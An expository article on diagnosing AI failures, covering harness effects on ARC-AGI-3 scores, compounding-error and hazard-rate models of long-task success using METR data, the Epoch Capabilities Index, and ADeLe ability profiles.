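Suppose a model playing cd82 works out in its private reasoning that it should turn the bucket twice and then dip it, but replies with only the name of the next key. On the next turn it sees the grids and the list of moves but not the plan, so it has to interpret the game again and may arrive at a different theory. An analyst who reads all the private reasoning in order would think the model had the right idea and then abandoned it, which resembles ARC Prize's description of GPT-5.5.

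The model may also need several turns to work out the plan. If the software discards its progress after each turn, the plan never appears in the record. The model, like Opus, then seems unable to combine two simple observations.

Dropped messages can have a similar effect. Opus took 37 actions on the first level of ka59. If the 42-grid limit applied to that run, the earliest grids from the first level began to be dropped a few moves into the second. A note that clicking fills the targets could remain after the grids that might have contradicted it were gone, and the model would seem to be persisting in a false belief.

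These would be cases of what Bi and colleagues call insufficient context, not attention failures.

Lost memory doesn't explain everything in these examples. Opus made its two observations about the bucket within six steps, when all the grids still fit in its context, so it could have worked out the connection again. GPT-5.5 may also have lost less than the scored runs suggest. If the descriptions it wrote in analysis mode were part of its replies, the software carried them forward.

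### How far OpenAI's experiment reaches

OpenAI sells access to GPT-5.6 Sol and ends its article by recommending the interface it used, so it has an interest in the result. It also changed both settings together, so the tripled score doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, while ARC Prize had analysed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. If the same settings had tripled GPT-5.5's score of 0.43%, it would still have reached only about 1.3%.

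Before the launch, ARC Prize had found that the software around a model as old as these could determine its result. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its own history. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses designed around particular games don't carry over to new ones, so it excluded them from its official scores. In its paper, ARC Prize also describes managing the context as a central challenge of the benchmark, and says that a simple rolling window of past grids quickly uses up the available space.

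Whether the standard harness is unfair depends on what it should measure. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On that view, a model has planned badly if it knows that only its reply will be kept and still doesn't record its plan there. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available to them, so they have had little need to learn to take such notes. The human testers, whose results set the standard, could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

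ARC Prize partly accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but not software designed for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". Another dispute was whether the interface used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Anthropic's already had. If it did, Opus 4.7 may have kept more of its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did, and lost memory would explain less of Opus 4.7's failure.

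The headline comparison between the two companies' models is also unreliable because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.16% comes from the semi-private ones. The April version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. The increase from 13.3% to 38.3% doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI used the same model and games for both scores.

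### Higher scores on the standard harness

Later models did much better without OpenAI's settings. Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, according to Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Opus 5 scored 30.16% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). All three are Anthropic models, so differences between companies' interfaces are unlikely to explain the increase. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. If lost memory had been the only obstacle, these scores should have stayed low, because the harness still discarded reasoning.

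Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 may not come from better reasoning alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the lead to stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

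Better notes probably helped too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own, more precisely than earlier models did. One note listed which mechanisms to extend or shorten, by how much and in what order. A model that writes such notes loses less when the software deletes its private reasoning.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. It ran both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

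| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's experiment, because the benchmark's makers ran it and compared the same model on the same games. At every effort level, Astra scored at least 35 points lower on the standard harness than on the Provider Adapter. Effort greatly affected its score on the standard harness but had almost no effect on the Provider Adapter. One explanation is that, on the standard harness, Astra used much of its reasoning to recover what it had already worked out. This would also explain why it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses.

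The bottom row also hints at which setting matters. If "none" means that Astra produced no private reasoning, there was none to preserve, so the gain of more than 60 points must come mainly from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps without private reasoning it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize didn't test either explanation.

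The foundation now reports both results because it considers them measures of different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

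Software can also raise the scores of other companies' models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 with the developer's own harness, which keeps the full history in a file. ARC Prize hasn't verified the claim. The harness also let the model write and run programs, so better memory may be only part of the reason for the score.

The format of the games could also be a cause. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini then needed an average of 29 steps per level and people needed 47, so the human advantage in efficiency disappeared. This suggests that models may have had trouble with the visual and spatial parts of the originals. But some of the puzzles were spatial and could not be copied exactly, and text may have made the games harder for people as well as easier for the model.

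### What a trace leaves out

ARC Prize's descriptions of the runs may all be accurate, but the cause it infers from them is less certain. Opus failed to combine its observations about the bucket, and GPT-5.5 kept returning to familiar games. However, the analysts had the complete record and a correct strategy for each game, while the model had only the part of the record that the harness passed on. A connection that was obvious to the analysts may have depended on thoughts that the model could no longer see.

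A trace can therefore support a diagnosis of poor reasoning only if the analyst also reconstructs the model's exact input at each step. If a plan was in that input and the model ignored it, the fault is probably the model's. If the software removed the plan, the trace alone can't show whether the model would have followed it.

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to rerun GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the same games under four conditions: with the original harness, with only the reasoning retained, with only the history summarised, and with both changes. The analysts could then count how often each pattern occurred. Existing tests of GPT-5.5 with other software can't replace this experiment. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) ran the model on all 25 public games, but as a coding agent, which can also write programs to help it play.

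The software clearly caused a large share of the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The cause is still unsettled for the two models that ARC Prize analysed. Their successors did better on the standard harness, so the older models probably had real weaknesses in reasoning, note-taking or familiarity with such games, but the replays can't show which of these mattered most.

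## Long tasks: what a single error rate predicts

Diagnosing failed runs one by one, as ARC Prize did, takes a lot of work. If every step of a task carried the same risk of failure, a developer could forecast how often a model would succeed on longer tasks without that work. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has used a constant error rate to argue that language models can't reliably produce long answers.

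### The compounding argument

Suppose a model makes an error with probability e at each step, and one error spoils the result. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e at 1%, the model succeeds in 90% of 10-step runs, 37% of 100-step runs and 0.004% of 1,000-step runs. LeCun applies this to tokens, arguing that each one has some chance of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so the chance that the whole answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. Training can reduce e but can't eliminate it, so he concludes that a real solution requires models that are not autoregressive, meaning they don't build an answer token by token from their own earlier output.

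Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

The argument does not need the first two assumptions. If at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model has at least a 0.1% chance of making an error it will never repair, its success rate over n steps is at most 0.999ⁿ, even if the risk varies and errors are linked. That limit is about 37% at 1,000 steps and 0.005% at 10,000. One reason to expect errors to last is that models learn largely from finished texts, which seldom show a writer making the kind of mistake a model makes and then correcting it. A model may therefore treat its own false statement as a fact and build on it, and errors in the context can make further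 errors more likely, as in the running-sum experiments.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people use. A model can write a wrong sum in its reasoning trace, check it and correct it, so at least some errors are recoverable. An agent that runs its own code also gets error messages, which can alert it to a mistake. And a question usually has many correct answers, so an unexpected token isn't necessarily an error.

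A defender of the argument can reply that e should count only the errors that are never repaired. This preserves the formula but makes it much less useful for forecasting, because a model's overall error rate no longer gives e. The value of e also changes whenever the model or its software gets better at checking, and measurement is needed to show whether it stays above some fixed minimum. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a two-state model, in which a run can go off track and come back, on tasks where a strict checker such as Lean examines each step. The post reports no results from this test.

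### Time horizons and half-lives

The best-known measurements of success on long tasks come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, they fitted the curve

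success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. By March 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to METR (2026) in a note on its modelling choices. These are human working times, and the agent may take more or less time itself.

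An agent that can manage an 8-hour task may fail at a 16-hour task, even though the longer task looks like two 8-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that this is because agents have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, and Ord measures it per minute of human working time. An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, also called its 50% time horizon. If its half-life is one hour, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

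The proposal also predicts the horizon at any other success rate p:

p horizon = 50% horizon × ln p / ln 0.5.

For an 80% success rate, the predicted task length is 0.32 times the agent's half-life, and for 99% it is about 1/70 of the half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would be 80% reliable on tasks of 19 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which Ord considers close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise.

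Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These curves fitted about as well overall as METR's own, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

He made no formal statistical comparison, claimed only that the hazard rate was roughly constant, and didn't know whether the pattern held for other sets of tasks. It didn't hold for people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but still succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. People may be better at correcting mistakes, or the average may have mixed people of different ability. A footnote adds that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the overall hazard rate would seem to fall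 even if it were constant within every task.

### A failure rate that seems to fall

A constant hazard rate covers only one of the reasons why long tasks might be hard. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post by a researcher who has worked at METR, lists five:

- Long tasks are less clearly defined and require more judgement or taste.
- They require specialised knowledge that the model may lack.
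- They take more steps, which gives more chances for random failure.
- They take the model beyond the lengths it met in training, or fill its context with its own errors.
- They require better management of time and resources.

The researcher doubts that missing knowledge explains METR's results, because models seem to know the relevant fields well. Random failure is probably part of the explanation, but the researcher objects to a simple version of it because agents have different time horizons in different domains and the measured failure rate falls as a task goes on. METR also avoids long tasks that split trivially into short ones, so its ten-hour tasks are not just ten one-hour tasks in a row.

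The post doesn't say which analysis found the falling rate, but the claim matches one by Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^κ).

Here λ sets the timescale, and κ determines whether the hazard rate stays constant (κ = 1), falls over time (κ < 1) or rises (κ > 1). Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model. They clustered between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and were about 0.37 for people. He suggested that agents overcome problems as they go, so a run that has survived for a while will probably succeed.

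Because of this result, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The change matters most for tasks far from the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 89% of 10-minute tasks and 0.4% of 8-hour tasks if the rate were constant, but 79% and 9% if κ were 0.6.

However, the data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton's comparison with METR's logistic curve found that each curve fitted better for seven models. METR tested several curves on task families left out of the fitting and found that the Weibull and most versions of the logistic predicted about equally well. Their predictions still differ greatly at high reliability. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve.

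A more basic problem is that the data record only whether each attempt succeeded or failed, not how the failure rate changed during the run. When the curve shows a lower rate at eight hours than at one, it compares eight-hour tasks with different tasks that take one hour. Hamilton warns that the time a task takes a human and its difficulty are almost inseparable in these data.

### Two fixed rates that look like one falling rate

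A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. An agent works on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant chance of a fatal error at each step of 1% on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. Someone who doesn't know that the tasks are of two kinds measures a 62.7% success rate at 10 steps and calculates a single error rate of about 4.6% per step.

| Steps | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Forecast from one rate | Risk at the next step for surviving runs |
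|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5% | 30.5% | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | under 0.1% | 18.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

At 50 steps the agent succeeds three times as often as forecast, and at 100 steps about 20 times as often. The last column shows why. At the start, half of the runs are on hard tasks, so the average risk is 5.5%. Most of the runs on hard tasks soon fail. After 10 steps, 72% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and after 50 steps more than 99% are. The average risk therefore falls towards 1%, although the agent gets no better at either sort of task.

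METR's tasks do vary in this way. Kwa and colleagues say that tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in difficulty for models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) allowed for these differences in a statistical model, which shifted the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem is general. Whenever β is 1 or less, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazard rates that differ from task to task, or from tasks whose rates rise as they go on. The same is true of any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1, so Hamilton's estimates can't show that the rate falls within a task. In a simulation where every task had a constant rate, Zhao's Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which is below Hamilton's range for the leading models.

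### What repeated runs reveal

Running the same task more than once can distinguish between the explanations. In the mixture, two runs of the same 10-step task both succeed 47.0% of the time, averaged over easy and hard tasks, which is also the success rate for a single run of 20 steps. The figures must match because, with a constant error rate, two runs of 10 steps carry exactly the same risks as one run of 20.

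Now suppose instead that all tasks are equally hard and the risk really does fall during a run, with overall success again 62.7% at 10 steps and 47.0% at 20. Two 10-step runs would both succeed only 39.3% of the time (0.627²), less often than one 20-step run, because both have to get through the riskier early steps. If the risk rose during a run, two short runs would both succeed more often than one run of twice the length.

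Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs. The test estimates how many times longer a task must be for one run to succeed only as often as two runs of the shorter task both succeed. This factor is 2 if the error rate is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises. For GPT-5 on the original set of tasks, the factor was about 1.2 (95% interval roughly 1.1 to 1.4), counting only pairs of runs started at different times.

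No model's interval lay entirely above 2 in any of Zhao's main analyses, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. The interval lay entirely below 2 for all five frontier models in the original set, which suggests that their failure rate rises.

The evidence for a rising rate is weaker in METR's newer set of 228 tasks. Nine of ten frontier models had intervals below 2 when Zhao used all suitable tasks, but none did when the analysis kept only tasks with measured human times. That restriction also removes most of the longest tasks, because METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

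Zhao's test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption. If a shared software fault makes several runs fail together, the runs agree more often and the rate wrongly seems to rise. Pairing runs started at different times reduces this problem but doesn't remove the effect of faults that last for days.

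Finally, predicting from a single error rate requires a longer task to behave like a shorter one that continues. Human time may be too uneven a measure of task length for this to hold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's tasks are for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty grows faster than human time over part of the range, the failure rate per human minute will seem to rise even if the agent's chance of failing at each step stays the same.

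A direct test would vary the length of one task and track the errors at each step. The running-sum experiment did this and found a rising error rate. But its task was very repetitive, and an agent that debugs software gets far more feedback.

### Errors that the agent corrects

Feedback matters because an error that gets corrected may not affect the result. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of its steps, and a check catches a share c of those errors and corrects them at once. The rate of uncorrected errors is then 0.05 × (1 − c). The table gives the forecast for 100 steps. In the last column, one run in ten also starts from a bad plan that no check catches.

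| Slips caught | Uncorrected errors per step | Success with a sound plan | Success if 10% of plans are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

The agent makes errors equally often in every row, so a developer who put its 5% error rate into LeCun's formula would forecast a 0.6% chance of success each time.

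Unlike a slip, a bad plan can pass a check at every step, so better checking of individual steps cannot raise success above 90% in this example.

Bad plans also make forecasts based on short tasks too pessimistic. With 90% of slips caught and 10% of plans bad, the agent succeeds on 85.6% of 10-step tasks. If we assume that all the failures come from a risk that recurs at every step, we would forecast 21% success on 100-step tasks, but the true figure is 54.5%. The agent chooses its plan only once, so the risk of a bad plan doesn't grow with the length of the task.

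These calculations assume that a slip is caught either at once or never. In Miranda's two-state model, an agent can also recover later. If it has a 5% chance of going off track at each step, and a 45% chance of getting back on track at each step after that, it will be on track 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, of the time in the long run, so its success rate levels off near 90% however long the task is. Real tasks probably fall between the two models, because an agent can rewrite a faulty program but can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

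Some evidence suggests that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 runs, and o1 did so in 2. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones.

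### When one rate is enough

A single error rate predicts success on long tasks well if the tasks are about equally difficult, the risk per step stays about the same, and the agent's ability to correct errors doesn't change with task length. It can also work for short extrapolations when these conditions fail. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the rate fitted at 10 steps predicts a 57.1% success rate at 12 steps, close to the true 58.4%.

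METR's 50% horizons are useful for a similar reason, because they usually fall where there is plenty of data. Even for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was near the edge of the task set, reasonable alternative curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

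A single curve can still give odd results when it has to fit different kinds of failure. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

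A falling hazard rate doesn't prove, though, that an agent makes different kinds of error. Every failure in the mixture could be an attention failure, for example if the hard tasks have email threads with many similar addresses and the easy ones have threads with few. The rate could also fall because the riskiest steps come first, or because the agent learns as it works.

An agent can have a constant error rate even if it makes several kinds of error. Suppose it has a 2% risk of a fatal logic error and a 3% risk of a fatal attention failure at every step. Its combined risk is a steady 4.9%, and that single rate is enough to predict its chance of success on a task of any length. At 50 steps it succeeds 8% of the time. Eliminating the attention failures would raise this to 36%, while eliminating the logic errors would raise it to only 22%, but we can't tell from the success curve which kind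 of error to work on.

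## Whether one score predicts as well as a profile of abilities

If a model's error rate stays the same, a developer can use its results on short tasks to predict how it will do on longer tasks of the same sort. Predicting from one sort of task to another, such as from mathematics to coding, only works if models that are good at one also tend to be good at the other, which is largely the case. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

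### One number for general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this agreement to combine many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope a, the model's expected score is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, the formula gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27% and GPT-5 73%.

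The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, although the correlation is high partly because Epoch AI calculates the index from their scores. The index also tracked success on long tasks. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation between models a single dimension explains. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, explained about half of the variance.

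Suppose that models take 20 benchmarks whose scores all vary equally. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each component would capture about 5% of the variance. If every pair had the same correlation r, the first component would capture (1 + 19r)/20 of the variance, which is one half when r is about 0.47. Half of the variance is therefore far more than the first component would capture by chance. But this variance is in models' scores on whole benchmarks, so the result doesn't mean that the index can predict half of a model's answers, or that half of its failures have the same cause.

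Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike. Most of the remaining components were no larger than those in random data, though the second was borderline. The second component was high for models that were good at operating computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Claude.

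### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general dimension. Models may have one underlying ability that affects all tasks, or many separate abilities that rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Either would produce similar benchmark scores. The Claude dimension is slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally strong at mathematics.

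Differences in the models' ages also inflate the correlations. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will tend to correlate when the models span many years.

Even a perfect correlation between scores on two tests wouldn't show that the failures on both have the same cause. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a test of rare facts, and 30%, 50% and 70% on a test of scheduling. The correlation is 1, but supplying the missing facts would fix the failures on the first test and might not fix any on the second. Abilities can also improve at different rates, as in the Gemma 3 family, where storage of facts improved faster than recall.

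One score can also hide a difference that matters to a user. Suppose half of a test depends on knowledge and half on reasoning. Model A answers 90% of the knowledge questions and 50% of the reasoning questions correctly, and model B does the reverse. Both score 70%. On a new test with four knowledge questions for every reasoning question, A would score 82% and B 58%.

### Rating what each question demands

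The main case for a profile is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced the method, and the journal *Nature* published the latest version, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in April 2026. They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and rated each one on 18 scales:

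- Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and searching a text for information.
- Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one, and volume is how much work it contains.

A task of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, has a higher volume than a single addition but the same demand for quantitative reasoning. It is harder only because there are more chances to make a mistake.

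Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question one step higher. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o assigned the ratings, using written instructions with three examples for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample. The average agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings was 0.86, on an index where values above 0.7 generally count as good. A separate rating, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

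### From test results to a profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, such as knowledge of the natural sciences, Zhou and colleagues take three steps:

1. They keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating than natural science.
2. They calculate the share that the model answers correctly at each level.
3. They fit a falling curve to these shares and estimate the level at which the model would answer half the questions correctly. That level is its ability.

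Repeating this for every scale gives a profile of 18 numbers. On natural science, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 and answers 62% of the selected questions correctly. If the test contained many more copies of the level-5 questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. A profile therefore depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does.

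Zhou and colleagues give an example of using a profile of four abilities. A model with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its level on the second ability is below what the question demands, and its surplus on the third doesn't make up for that.

Profiles can also explain why a model scores very differently on tests with similar labels. Zhou and colleagues compared the results of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B on four benchmarks labelled as reasoning tests. The model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning.

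| Benchmark | Accuracy | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low in reasoning, typically 2 or less |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Lower in reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Easier in reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but high in scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4 or 5 on some scales |

The model does slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, although GPQA requires less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge GPQA requires.

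Across 15 models, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason before answering did better at mathematics and logic, and also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. An overall score would combine these separate gains into one number.

### Predicting success on a new question

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. A random forest is a program that combines many decision trees, each of which splits questions by rules such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. The forest learns from the model's results on other questions and bases its predictions on a question's 19 ratings, without directly using the model's 18-number ability profile.

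They compared it with two programs that predict from the text of the question. One is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The other is a random forest that uses GloVe, an older method of representing words as numbers. They again used AUROC, which here measures how well a program separates successes from failures.

On new questions from familiar tasks, the demand ratings gave an AUROC of about 0.84, about the same as the fine-tuned Llama. When the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, the ratings scored 0.81, the fine-tuned Llama 0.79 and GloVe 0.74. When they left out whole benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75, and the fine-tuned Llama and GloVe fell much further.

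The probabilities predicted from the demand ratings were also accurate. On familiar tasks, they differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned Llama. On new benchmarks, they differed by about 4 points.

Predicting success from a model's average accuracy gives an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, because every question gets the same probability of success. In the earlier example, knowing whether a question depends on knowledge or reasoning would raise the AUROC for model A from 0.5 to about 0.74.

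This comparison puts single scores at a disadvantage, because any information about the questions would beat an average. A fairer comparison would include a program that gives each model one ability and each question one overall difficulty, as the ECI does for whole benchmarks. None of the programs in the main comparison works this way, but Zhou and colleagues report that smaller subsets of their scales predicted far less well than the full set. A single score may still be enough to choose the better of two models for general use, but it can't show which of the user's questions the chosen model will get wrong.

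All 15 models predate March 2025, when the first version of the paper appeared. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the collection has few very hard questions and that the scales will need higher levels as models improve. At the final stage, they removed about 12% of the questions because two model graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. The remaining questions are therefore probably easier to mark than many real tasks.

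### Demands are not kinds of failure

ADeLe predicts whether a model will fail, but doesn't test what went wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest diagnosing a failure by looking for a demand that exceeds the model's ability, which gives only a plausible cause. For example, a model may fail a question that demands a lot of chemistry because it misread a number, even though it could do the chemistry.

The scales also match the five kinds of failure only loosely. The knowledge scales correspond to factual errors, logical reasoning to logic errors, and searching a text to attention failures. No scale measures planning, and a missed insight might involve several abilities.

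The ratings are still useful for finding out what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found that results on MedCalcBench, which is meant to measure medical calculation, depend mainly on whether a model can find the necessary information in the text. A developer who blamed a low score on poor arithmetic or missing medical knowledge could work on the wrong problem.

### How errors change with model size

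In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors themselves. Their system translates each step of a model's reasoning into Prolog, a programming language for logic. It then checks whether the premises so far are consistent, and whether they could all be true while the step's conclusion is false. If they could, the system can give a counterexample, which in the delivery example would be a garden centre that closes at four.

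A bad translation can make a sound step look invalid, so the system translates each step in two ways and compares the results. Translation errors affected 20.1% of cases before this check and almost none after three rounds of corrections.

Cui and colleagues compared the errors of four models. The two smallest, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, often made arithmetic mistakes and left out necessary premises. The largest, GPT-OSS-20B, made relatively few arithmetic mistakes, and more of its errors were structural, such as applying a rule that doesn't exist or confusing one type of object with another. Cui and colleagues recommend helping small models to complete their premises and checking larger ones for invented rules.

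These are shares of each model's errors, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more errors of that kind. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 10 of them invented rules, and a large one makes 20 errors, 6 of them invented rules. Invented rules make up 30% of the large model's errors and only 10% of the small model's, even though the large model invents fewer rules.

The evidence for a general trend is weak. The models come from three developers and differ in training as well as size, and even the largest is small by current standards. SymDiag had an F1 score of 70.7 for detecting faulty reasoning on 240 examples that people had checked. That check did not cover whether the system had named the right type of error.

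### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Errors of any type can be consistent or inconsistent. The delivery assistant might give the same false weight limit for a bridge in every run, or overlook the new address in only one run out of ten. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

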